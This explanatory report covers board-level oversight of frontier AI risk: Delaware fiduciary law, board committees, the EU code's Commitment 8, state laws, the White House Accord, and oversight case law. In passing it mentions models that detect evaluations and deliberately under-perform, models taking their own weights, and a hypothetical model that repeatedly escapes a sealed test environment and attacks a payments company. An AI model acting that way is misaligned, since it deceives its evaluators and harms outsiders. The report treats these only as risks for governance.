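# Board-level oversight of AI systemic risk

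## What does it mean for a board to oversee AI risk?

Board-level oversight of AI risk means that a company's directors supervise how it handles the risk of severe harm from its most capable AI models. Executives and researchers decide how to build and test a model. The directors make sure the testing is done properly, take or approve the largest decisions, and replace executives who do the job badly. Companies that build such models increasingly give this task to a board committee, a small group of directors with a defined brief. OpenAI has one, the Safety and Security Committee. In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary pledge that Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, six companies each promised to have one.

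### What a board does

Many large American companies are chartered in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter requires their business to be run "by or under the direction of a board of directors". In a sizable company, the directors set the direction and leave management to others. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide on the state's website, lists the long-term business plan and the hiring and firing of executive officers among the board's decisions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes principles of corporate governance, adds annual budgets, major capital spending and acquisitions, and expects the board to decide how much of each kind of risk the company will accept.

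Directors rely on other people to train and test models. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen outside experts. They need to consider only information that matters to the decision in front of them, though *The Delaware Way* warns them not to accept it blindly. A director who votes to release a model has therefore, at best, confirmed that competent people checked it, that they were free to report what they found, and that their report supports the decision.

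A single director cannot order anything, because the board acts by majority vote. A director who is worried about a model can ask questions and cast one vote. Stockholders elect the directors and can usually remove them by majority vote, with or without cause.

Some countries have two-tier systems, with a management board of executives and a separate supervisory board that has no executives. In others, such as the United States, executives and outsiders sit on one board. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that deals with the most capable AI models, covers both structures with the phrase "supervisory function", which means the part of a company's governing body that oversees executives, as distinct from the part that runs the business. On a single board, the same people may both oversee executives and run the business, and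 a chief executive who is also a director helps oversee her own work unless the other directors meet without her.

### Systemic risk and the safety framework

In banking, systemic risk means roughly that one failure spreads to the rest of the system. AI regulators instead use the term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Examples include the concerns in the White House Accord, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems they were not meant to enter. The EU's AI Act ties the term to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to qualify once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. The experts who led the drafting of the Commission's chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would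 fall under the duties for these models. They also warned that the fixed threshold could bring in hundreds of models within a few years.

A safety framework is a developer's written rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and for responding when a model reaches a threshold. The European Commission's chapter gives a fairly full list of what belongs in one. The developer names the points in development at which it will run quick tests. It sorts risks into tiers, explains how much risk it will accept and why, and describes the safeguards that a model at each tier needs. It also estimates when its models will reach the next tier, states who is responsible for what, and sets out how the framework may change. Much of a framework's value is that the developer can decide how much risk to tolerate before it has a particular model with a launch date and customers waiting.

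Several kinds of decision follow from a framework, and a board could keep any of them for itself or leave them all to executives. The most obvious is whether to release a model to customers. The decision to use a model internally comes earlier and gets less attention. A company can put a model to work on its own code and research before anyone outside sees it, and the Commission's chapter covers models that a company develops or uses as well as those it sells. Even earlier, the company decides whether to begin or continue a training run that will probably produce a model above some threshold. It also decides how much to spend on security, which affects how easily a thief, or the model itself, could take the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). After an accident or an attack, somebody has to decide whether to cut off access and whom to tell.

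Slightly raising a threshold in the framework may determine the outcome of a dozen later release decisions, even though the change can look like paperwork. It is therefore odd for a board to watch releases closely but leave the framework to management.

### Committees and their powers

Boards delegate to committees partly to save time and partly to avoid conflicts of interest. A few directors can examine one subject in more depth than a full board with a crowded agenda. Executives should not set their own pay or audit their own accounts, so boards give such questions to non-executive directors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) notes that listed companies in the United States have standing committees for audit, pay and the nomination of directors. Risk committees are common in finance and less so elsewhere. The OECD sees some value in separating them from audit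 committees, which otherwise have too much to do.

Boards want independent directors on such committees, meaning directors who are not part of management and have no tie judged likely to sway their decisions. The usual tests of independence list disqualifying facts, such as a job at the company, a large business relationship or a relative in management. A person can pass them all and know nothing about machine learning. Fan and Nguyen propose that state law require AI start-ups to form a safety committee of three independent directors, all AI safety experts. They also describe the venture capital world around these start-ups as one where everyone knows of each other. That may make it hard to find many people who are both expert and unconnected.

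A board decides how much power to give a committee it creates. Under the Delaware Code, a committee may exercise any power of the full board "to the extent provided in the resolution" that sets it up, or in the company's bylaws. The narrow exceptions are that a committee may not change the bylaws or approve most matters on which stockholders must vote. An outsider can therefore infer very little about a committee's power from its name. One "safety committee" may have a right to a quarterly briefing, while another may have final authority over every release. The board can ordinarily revoke by resolution any power it granted by resolution, and the full board stays responsible for the result.

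The board powers that matter here are to be informed, to advise, to approve and to halt. Suppose a model is ready for release and due to launch in nine days. The company's framework requires extra safeguards before the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. The company's testers scored the model just below that threshold, but an outside team running a similar test scored it just above. The company's testers think the outside team scored too generously, and the outside team disagrees.

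A committee with only a right to information receives the results, but how much it learns depends largely on how that right is worded. A right to "a summary" may get members one line stating that the model stayed below the threshold, while a right to the underlying reports before launch lets them see the dispute. Members can ask questions and take their worry to the full board, which can overrule the chief executive, but they cannot delay anything themselves.

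If the committee may also advise, it can recommend that the company repeat the test with a scoring method both teams accept. The chief executive has to hear the recommendation but may launch anyway. The advice still carries some weight because it leaves a written record that directors wanted to wait.

An approval right shifts the burden of persuasion to management, which needs an answer by the ninth day. The launch cannot go ahead until the committee consents, so the company has to wait if members disagree or have not finished reading. The committee can also attach conditions, such as limiting the model to a few hundred vetted customers while a third team runs the test.

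A power to halt lets the committee stop something already under way, without waiting for a request. Suppose the committee approved the release, and a month later new evidence favours the outside team. The approval right no longer helps, but a power to halt lets the committee withdraw the model. If it does nothing, the model stays on sale, whereas inaction under an approval right blocks the release.

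These powers can be roughly ranked from weaker to stronger, though the power to halt is not just a stronger form of the approval right. A committee that can halt but whose approval isn't required will stop only what it hears about in time, while a committee with only the approval right has no say once the model is out. Neither power is much use if the committee never learns of the second test. The committee that Fan and Nguyen propose would rank fairly low. It would recommend a compliance framework to the board and require periodic audits, but they do not mention a power to block a release.

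### Whom the directors serve

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. The form of the organisation determines whose interests they must pursue.

Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. The law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) summarises Delaware law as letting directors weigh the interests of other groups only so far as this serves the stockholders' financial interests. A board can still refuse to release a disputed model, because directors may not break the law for profit and a catastrophe traced to the model could destroy the company. But the board has to justify the refusal by the company's own long-term interest.

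A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the stockholders' interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also requires them to weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Directors therefore have a reason to protect outsiders, but outsiders have no claim on them, and only sizeable stockholders may sue over how the directors balance these interests. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes a ruling of July 2026 in which the court confirmed that PBC directors serve a different purpose from directors of ordinary companies. The court also applied a generous test to their decisions, under which a decision passes if the directors are informed and disinterested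 and a sensible person could approve the choice. A PBC board that delays the disputed model would very likely meet that test, and one that releases it probably would too.

The remaining form is a nonprofit that controls a company. A nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors serve its charitable purpose. According to Runquist's *Duties and Liabilities of Directors of Nonprofits* (2014), a law-firm guide, one of their principal duties is to know that purpose and see that the organisation pursues it. Directors answer to public authorities, mainly the tax agencies and the state attorney general. They may use committees, but the California Attorney General tells charities that the board cannot delegate its ultimate decision-making role.

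A nonprofit parent usually controls a company through the right to choose its directors. Delaware law lets a company attach that right to a particular class of stock, so the nonprofit can hold that class while investors own most of the shares. The company still has its own board, which has duties to the company's stockholders, and a person who sits on both boards has two sets of interests to serve. It matters which of the two boards a safety committee belongs to.

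Directors tend to respond to whoever can replace them, not just to the company's legal form. Fan and Nguyen note that investors in venture-backed start-ups commonly insist on board seats and often hold most of the votes.

### Why ordinary oversight fits this risk badly

Stockholders can lose no more than they put in, which distorts the decision when most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a hypothetical company is worth $100 billion, and releasing a model would add $2 billion to that but carry a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of damage and bankrupting the company. The stockholders' expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so the release looks worthwhile to them. For everyone together, the expected loss from the damage alone is $10 billion, far more than the $2 billion gain. A board could be careful, honest and loyal to its stockholders and still release the model.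 A committee does not help, because its members owe the same duties as the other directors. A public benefit corporation or a controlling nonprofit might help, if its directors use their freedom to consider harm to others.

The evidence is also unusually hard for a director to judge. Outside directors seldom have the same access to information as managers, so the OECD recommends letting them talk directly to people such as the internal auditor and the chief risk officer. For company accounts, they can also rely on assurance, an independent check that controls exist and work, from a profession with settled standards. Independent checks and standards are much less developed for tests of dangerous capabilities. The signatories of the EU code acknowledge that how best to ensure the safety of these models "remains an evolving challenge". The code's glossary has an entry for models that detect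 an evaluation and deliberately under-perform, so a reassuring score may come from a safe model or from one that hid its capabilities. A committee with a budget can hire its own experts, but it will still have to decide which ones to believe.

Pace is another difficulty. A board that meets every quarter can follow a factory project that takes three years, but the disputed model above left nine days. Under the European Commission's chapter, a company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights. The law lets directors act quickly. In Delaware, they may meet by telephone, or act without a meeting if every member consents in writing, and two members of a committee of three normally make a quorum. Preparation is harder, because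 directors mostly have other jobs, and a committee that first hears of a test when two teams are already arguing about it has little time to form its own view.

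## What do laws, codes and pledges ask of boards?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law for the largest AI developers requires a company to set up a board committee on AI risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice treats a committee as a standard way to organise oversight, though signatories may choose another. In the White House Accord, which is also voluntary, six companies promised to have one, but the accord sets no penalty for breaking that promise.

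### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers can organise their boards as they like. The code of practice is more specific, with rules on who does what in Commitment 8. The full text of the commitment is in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Commission's text from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

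Measure 8.1, the core of the commitment, divides the work into four responsibilities:

- Oversight: supervising the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk.
- Ownership: managing the risk itself, running those processes and handling the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring: helping with the processes and keeping watch on them.
- Assurance: giving the board, or another independent body, a check on whether the processes are adequate.

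A signatory spreads these over up to five levels of its organisation. The top level is the board in its supervisory function, or "another suitable independent body". The executives are next, followed by the operational teams. Internal and external auditors make up the remaining levels, if the company has them. The signatory decides how to divide them to suit its structure and complexity.

Many arrangements could satisfy Measure 8.1, and a company might have to persuade the regulator that its own was good enough. The code therefore describes one arrangement in particular. A company that adopts all of it, as far as is appropriate to the risks of its models, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

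In that arrangement, a specific board committee, which can be an existing risk or audit committee, oversees systemic risk. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risk because their work creates it, and they assign parts of that responsibility to the managers of particular research fields or products. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors how the risk is managed, which includes conducting the risk assessments. That executive must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce the risk. Someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance to the board, with help from an internal audit function and, where appropriate, outside auditors.

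The rule against combining roles is probably the most demanding part. A head of research who was also in charge of assessing a model's risks would be judging work on which her own deadlines depend. But the people who understand a model best are often the ones who trained it, so separating the roles means the company loses some expertise, or at least has to hire more experts.

In the earlier example, two teams dispute a model's test results nine days before launch. Under the presumed arrangement, the head of product owns the risk and wants to launch on time. The chief risk officer, who does not run the product, is responsible for the assessment. The head of internal audit can examine whether the company followed its own testing procedure and report to the board's committee, which supervises the whole process. This division of labour is sensible, but Commitment 8 does not require anyone to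 get the committee's consent before the launch, or even to tell it about the dispute within the nine days. The committee might first hear of the disagreement months later, in an audit report on how the company runs its tests.

So the code has the committee supervise systemic risk and receive information about it, but gives it no power to approve or halt models. Elsewhere in the code, signatories agree to go ahead with a model only once they have found its risks acceptable, but Commitment 8 does not reserve that finding for the board.

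The board's part in adopting the safety framework is equally open. A signatory must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. In the chapter's glossary, "confirmed" means that the framework has received whatever approvals the applicable governance procedures require. If a company's procedures call only for the chief executive's signature, that signature appears to be enough. (Later changes to a framework raise the same problem in a sharper form.)

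### How independent, and how large?

Under the presumption, one or more "suitable independent bodies", such as councils or boards, may oversee systemic risk instead of a committee of the company's own board. This allows unusual structures, such as a nonprofit parent whose own committee oversees the company it controls. It may also allow weaker bodies, because the glossary strictly defines an "independent external" person, as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, but does not define an independent body. A council of outside advisers might count as suitable even if the chief executive appoints its members and can ignore them.

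The code sets no test of independence for committee members beyond requiring the committee to belong to the board "in its supervisory function". The glossary classes setting strategy and day-to-day management as executive work, and overseeing executives' decisions as supervisory work. A committee of directors who also run the company would be hard to describe as supervisory, but one that included a large investor would probably qualify. The presumption also does not require any member to understand machine learning.

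Signatories to the code accept that every measure should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. They describe interpreting the code this way as particularly important because AI develops so quickly. It would therefore be hard for a board to defend a committee that seldom meets as a way of satisfying the code. Demonstrating equal or superior safety by other, more efficient means counts as an advance under the code.

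The requirements are lighter for small and mid-sized firms. One director can take primary responsibility for oversight in place of a committee. At least one executive must support and monitor the risk processes, but that person is no longer explicitly barred from also running research or products. The board can also provide its own assurance by periodically assessing the processes, for example when it approves an assessment of the company's framework.

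The lighter rule is reasonable for a start-up with four directors, who could hardly fill several committees. It fits the purpose of the rules less well, because the danger from a model depends on what the model can do and who can get hold of it, and a firm with few employees can rent a great deal of computing power. The code's general principle is that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and practicable for the firm. When a small firm trains a model that could help build a weapon, those two aims conflict, and the lighter rule favours practicability.

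### Resources and culture

Under Measure 8.2, boards and executives oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk get adequate resources, including staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Such lists are a minimum under the glossary, so a company must provide every item.

Computing power is the least familiar item for most directors. A thorough test of a large model may take thousands of runs on chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. A board that checks only the safety team's headcount may not notice that the team spends weeks waiting for machines. Directors can check this fairly easily by comparing how much computing time the testers requested with how much they received, which requires no expertise in risks such as biological weapons.

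Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture", so that those responsible take a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk. It gives examples of such a culture instead of firm requirements. In these examples, leaders explain the framework clearly to staff, employees can challenge decisions about systemic risk, and their incentives do not encourage them to take too much of it. Staff also say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. Other examples concern internal reporting channels and protection from retaliation.

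Some of these signs of a company's culture could help a director more than a test score would. If a survey found that a third of the safety staff did not know how to report a concern, an outside director could see that something was wrong without having to judge any technical dispute. She could conclude less from a good result, because staff can be comfortable in a company whose tests are poor.

### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

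Most leading developers signed the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted all of it in 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted only the Safety and Security chapter, which includes Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show compliance by other appropriate methods. Meta therefore has no duty under the code to have a committee, but it must still satisfy the Commission that it assesses and reduces systemic risk.

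According to the same overview, the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models released earlier must comply by 2 August 2027. The Commission had no enforcement powers for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The Act also provides for fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

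A missing committee would probably not lead to a fine by itself, because fines are for breaches of the Act, which does not require a committee. It is more likely to matter after something else has gone wrong. For example, the Commission might ask how a signatory came to release a model without the safeguards that its framework calls for. A company that followed the presumed arrangement could produce its committee's minutes and its auditor's reports. One that did not would have to explain who was responsible for oversight, and the Commission might take a poor answer as a sign that its risk processes were inadequate in general.

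The Commission's AI Office checks whether signatories follow the code. Signatories give the office an unredacted copy of their framework, including its allocation of responsibilities, within five business days of confirming it. They also keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk so that they can show the office how they followed the code. The office can therefore read what a committee is meant to do and ask for evidence of what it did. Outsiders see less, since signatories publish only a summary of their framework, and only so far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

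It is less clear whether the office has enough staff to look closely at boards. When the code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They praised the existing staff but said they were few and constantly faced urgent deadlines. An official with limited time would have good reason to examine a model's test results before reading its developer's committee minutes.

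### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe the internal governance practices the company uses to ensure it carries out the rest.

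The law does not require a board committee or give directors a set role in approving a framework or a release. A company could meet the governance clause by describing a group of executives who meet every week, with no director involved. Under the law's whistleblower rules, however, directors receive reports of employees' concerns at least once a quarter.

If a company chooses to give its board a role in its framework, it becomes legally required to follow that arrangement, at least until it amends the framework. Suppose a developer's framework requires a board committee to approve any model above a certain threshold. If the company releases such a model without asking the committee, it has failed to follow its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

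A company that describes its committee's powers in detail gives the attorney general more promises to enforce than one that writes a vague paragraph about "appropriate oversight", so a careful lawyer might well advise the vague paragraph. The penalty is also small for companies of this size. A developer with the minimum annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in less than a day, so the publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry its directors more than the fine.

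New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. With the amendments agreed when the governor signed it, the act is much like the Californian law. It too relies on a framework that the developer writes for itself, and it does not require a board committee. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

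### The White House Accord

The accord goes further than either state law in one respect, because its signatories expressly promise a board committee. Its full title is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the main clauses of the one-page text.

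Under the accord, each company commits to four layers of controls and audits. First, internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These controls cover the accord's listed concerns, from biological threats to break-ins by the models. Second, the company empowers an internal team to make sure that the controls work and any problems are fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, the company promises to "designate an independent committee of the board", which will supervise the people operating and auditing the controls and receive their reports. The committee must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

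The signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also lists guests at the White House meeting who did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. The missing signatures of Microsoft and Amazon matter most here, because both companies develop large models. Both have accepted Commitment 8 by signing the EU code, while Meta has signed the accord but not the code.

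The accord is stricter than the EU code about the committee, which must be independent and belong to the board, although the quoted text does not define independence. The accord also requires each company to bring in an external auditor, whereas the code calls for external assurance only "as appropriate". But the accord lacks the code's rule that the executive who assesses risk must not run research or products, so an internal team could check the controls and still report to the head of research.

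The duty to make sure problems get fixed is broader than anything Commitment 8 gives a committee, but it comes without a stated power. If the external auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses one kind of break-in, and engineers need two months to repair it, the committee is responsible for the repair. But the accord's text does not give it the right to hold back the next model while the engineers work. A board that took the duty seriously would have to grant that right by resolution. The committee also cannot act on a problem that neither the company's teams nor its auditor finds.

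The word "designate" also lets a company give the task to an existing committee, such as its audit committee. That would be quick, but a committee already busy with financial work may have little time for AI. Even after an executive signs, the board still has to create any committee, and directors who were not at the White House lunch will decide how much power to delegate to it.

The executives also had a large part in writing the promise. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Zuckerberg began thinking about the idea at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch and Huang gathered support for it among the guests. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the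 text. The executives' role does not make the commitments insincere, but it may explain why the accord is so short and leaves so much to the companies, since executives at six competing firms had only days to agree on it.

Stan notes that the accord set no penalties and no timeline. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Until those are established, each company can choose its own auditor and agree with that auditor on what to test. The signatories also accept that it may make sense to write the four layers into law as the technology develops. If Congress did so, the layers would become enforceable.

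A company that ignored the pledge would still run some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company over misleading statements. Both would have to prove more than a broken promise, and the phrase "independent committee" is vague enough that a company could easily dispute whether it had broken the pledge.

### The milestones of December 2026

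Two months later, on 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set the first dates. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls. Each company also "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by that date to review compliance with the accord. The statement names SpaceX instead of xAI, so the committee in that case would presumably belong to SpaceX's board.

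The statement's wording is weakest on boards. The companies "agreed" to hire an auditor and "committed" to the minimum standards, but they will only "aim" for the committee to meet. A single meeting would meet the milestone. The meeting's subject is also narrower than the task in the accord, because a committee can review a company's compliance with a one-page document without examining any particular model.

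The order of the dates also creates a difficulty. A committee that meets at the end of January will have an auditor who has been in place for perhaps a month and internal standards that the company may have finished that week. The technical controls could still be missing. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quotes a passage of the statement under which the companies will announce "a roadmap and timeline" for those controls by 31 December. Each company will set its own schedule for the controls themselves. The first committee meetings will therefore probably review preparations and few audit results. This is a normal way to begin, but a company will be able to report that its committee met on time before anyone has tested whether its safeguards work.

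The task force can ask the companies about their progress, and publicity may push a company that has fallen behind to catch up. But the accord gives the government no right to inspect a committee's minutes or an auditor's report.

| Instrument | What the board must do | Who checks | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Commitment 8 (voluntary) | Oversee systemic risk, normally through a committee or another independent body, and oversee resources for managing it | The Commission's AI Office | Probably no fine for a missing committee alone; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaches of the AI Act |
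| California, SB 53 | No committee required; the company must follow any role for the board that its own framework sets out | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No committee required; the developer writes its own framework | New York's attorney general and an office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |
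| White House Accord (voluntary) | Designate an independent committee that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems; aim for it to meet by 31 January 2027 | Each company's internal team and the external auditor it hires | No penalty in the accord |

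## What do directors owe in law, and who can hold them to it?

Delaware courts rarely make directors pay for a decision that turned out badly. They may do so if directors made no honest attempt to learn about a central risk, or knew of a serious problem and chose to do nothing. In both cases the claim belongs to the company, so people harmed by a dangerous model cannot bring it. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) reports that roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware. OpenAI and Anthropic are also incorporated there.

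### The business judgment rule

When stockholders challenge a decision, the business judgment rule has the court presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the outcome. Unless the stockholders overcome that presumption, the court will not consider whether the decision was wise. If directors read two conflicting test reports, questioned both teams and released a model that then helped a criminal, they would win even if the judge thought they should have waited.

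The main reason for the rule is that a judge sees the case after the disaster, when the warning signs look obvious. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on risky mortgages, the court thought it almost impossible to tell afterwards whether directors had weighed a risk properly. If directors had to pay for every risk that turned out badly, they would also avoid many risks that their stockholders want them to take.

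Delaware also protects directors by letting a company's charter free them from paying damages for a breach of the duty of care, even when they were grossly negligent. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), a Delaware Court of Chancery case about the software company SolarWinds, Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock described such clauses as ubiquitous. The clauses cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith. In practice, therefore, a stockholder who wants money from directors has to show that they knew they were failing in their duty.

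### Two ways to bring an oversight claim

The business judgment rule gives less protection to directors who made no decision because nobody told them one was needed. Chancellor William Allen addressed that problem in the 1996 *Caremark* case, which is why oversight claims are also called *Caremark* claims. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for keeping them informed, and that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show bad faith. He also wrote that the claim was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

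Delaware's Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and set out two ways for a claim to succeed. Either the directors completely failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it. The usual evidence of a conscious failure is that the directors received a clear warning, or red flag, and ignored it. The court treated both failures as breaches of loyalty, so a charter clause does not excuse them.

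The stockholders in *Stone* lost. Their bank had paid $50 million in penalties because employees failed to comply with an anti-money-laundering law, but its board had put considerable resources into compliance and received periodic reports. The court would not infer bad faith from the system's failure.

### Ice cream and aircraft

For years after *Stone*, most of these claims failed early. The turning point was a case about Blue Bell, a company that made little besides ice cream. Inspectors had found problems at its plants since 2009. Its managers received five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten more in 2014, but the board's minutes record no discussion of them. In 2015 three people died. Blue Bell recalled everything it had sold, laid off more than a third of its staff and had to accept emergency financing that diluted its stockholders.

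A lower court dismissed the claim because Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and outside audits, and its managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Writing as Delaware's chief justice, Strine (2019) reversed that ruling in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The claim concerned the board's conduct, and the manuals and audits showed only what managers did. According to the complaint, the directors had no committee on food safety, no regular time set aside to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The complaint also alleged that the directors heard about a favorable audit but not about the tests that found contamination. Strine wrote that directors have wide discretion in designing a reporting system but must at least "try" to have one for the company's central risks. He called food safety "essential and mission critical" to Blue Bell because it sold only food.

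Two years later, Zurn (2021), in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, applied the same reasoning to aircraft. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX planes had crashed within five months, killing everyone on board. The audit committee dealt with risk in general, but its charter did not mention aircraft safety. According to the complaint, the committee never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX during its development. The directors pointed out that they had followed the plane's progress towards certification by the federal regulator. Zurn was not persuaded, because they had followed it mainly to learn about production schedules and revenue.

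The Boeing stockholders also succeeded with the second kind of claim. The first crash was a red flag that no director could have missed, even without a reporting system. The chief executive wrote to the board about a week later and treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. The directors' first call about it was optional. In February 2019, they formally resolved to delay any investigation of their own, and the second crash happened the next month.

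Zurn had evidence suggesting that the directors knew what a board ought to do. After the second crash, one director proposed by email that the board spend a whole meeting on quality, and recalled another company where every board meeting had begun with product safety. Another director told the press that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the planes, which was untrue.

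Neither ruling found any director liable. Both judges took the stockholders' allegations as true and decided only that the cases could continue. Boeing's board then agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Cases that get this far tend to settle, so few judgments show how much oversight would have been enough. An $8 billion suit against Meta's directors and officers settled on the second day of trial in July 2025, according to an article by Yehonatan Shiman on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page. It was perhaps the first oversight claim against a listed company's director to go to trial.

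Evidence may now be harder to get. Delaware lets stockholders inspect some company records before they sue, and Boeing's stockholders obtained more than 44,100 documents this way. The state narrowed the right in 2025, so stockholders can normally expect formal material such as minutes and board presentations but not directors' emails. Formal material would have been enough in the Blue Bell case, where the main evidence was what the minutes left out. But the narrower right might not have produced the damaging emails in the Boeing case.

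### SolarWinds, and the line between law and business risk

In 2020, SolarWinds discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its main product. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon, and the company's shares lost almost 40% of their value. One of the company's passwords had been "solarwinds123". The full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the roughly two years before the attack, and neither of the two committees responsible for it had reported to the board on the subject.

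The Delaware Court of Chancery nevertheless dismissed the claim. One of the committees had received a briefing on cybersecurity in February 2019 and later added the subject to its charter. Glasscock thought this reporting system was "subpar", but a poor system is different from no system. Nobody had told the directors about the password, so they could not have consciously ignored it. The state's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (Valihura, 2023), adopting the lower court's reasons (SC Media, 2023).

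The decision also considers whether directors can be liable for failing to monitor a business risk when the company has broken no law, a question that matters more for AI. Blue Bell and Boeing sold products subject to safety regulation, but SolarWinds's stockholders could not identify a law the company had broken. They relied on Securities and Exchange Commission guidance on disclosure and a stock exchange's guide to cybersecurity, neither of which required particular security measures. Without a law requiring such measures, Glasscock reasoned, how much to spend on keeping criminals out is a matter of business risk, and weighing business risks is a board's central job. No Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk. He could imagine an extreme case in which a court might, and left the question open.

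The distinction between breaking the law and mismanaging business risk has a sensible basis. Directors may choose between a cautious plan and a bold one, but they may not break the law for profit. A judge can also tell more easily whether a company broke a rule than whether it took too much risk. But the distinction works badly for a new technology. Where lawmakers have not yet regulated a danger, a board that ignores it has, in law, only mismanaged a business risk, even if the possible harm is far worse than a listeria outbreak.

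Under Delaware law, directors owe a duty of oversight whether or not a statute covers AI. The D&O Diary argues that this duty fills the gap left by the lack of AI statutes, but it does so rather poorly, because after SolarWinds an oversight claim is weakest where no statute applies.

### A worked example

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). An example can therefore only show how a court might reason from the older cases.

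Suppose an AI developer tests its models in a sealed computer environment. Over ten months, its security staff record five occasions when a model reached the open internet. Managers fix each gap but tell none of the directors. The sixth time a model gets out, it breaks into a payments company's systems and stops the company's service for three days. The developer pays $4 billion in compensation. A pension fund that has owned shares in the developer throughout wants the directors to repay the developer.

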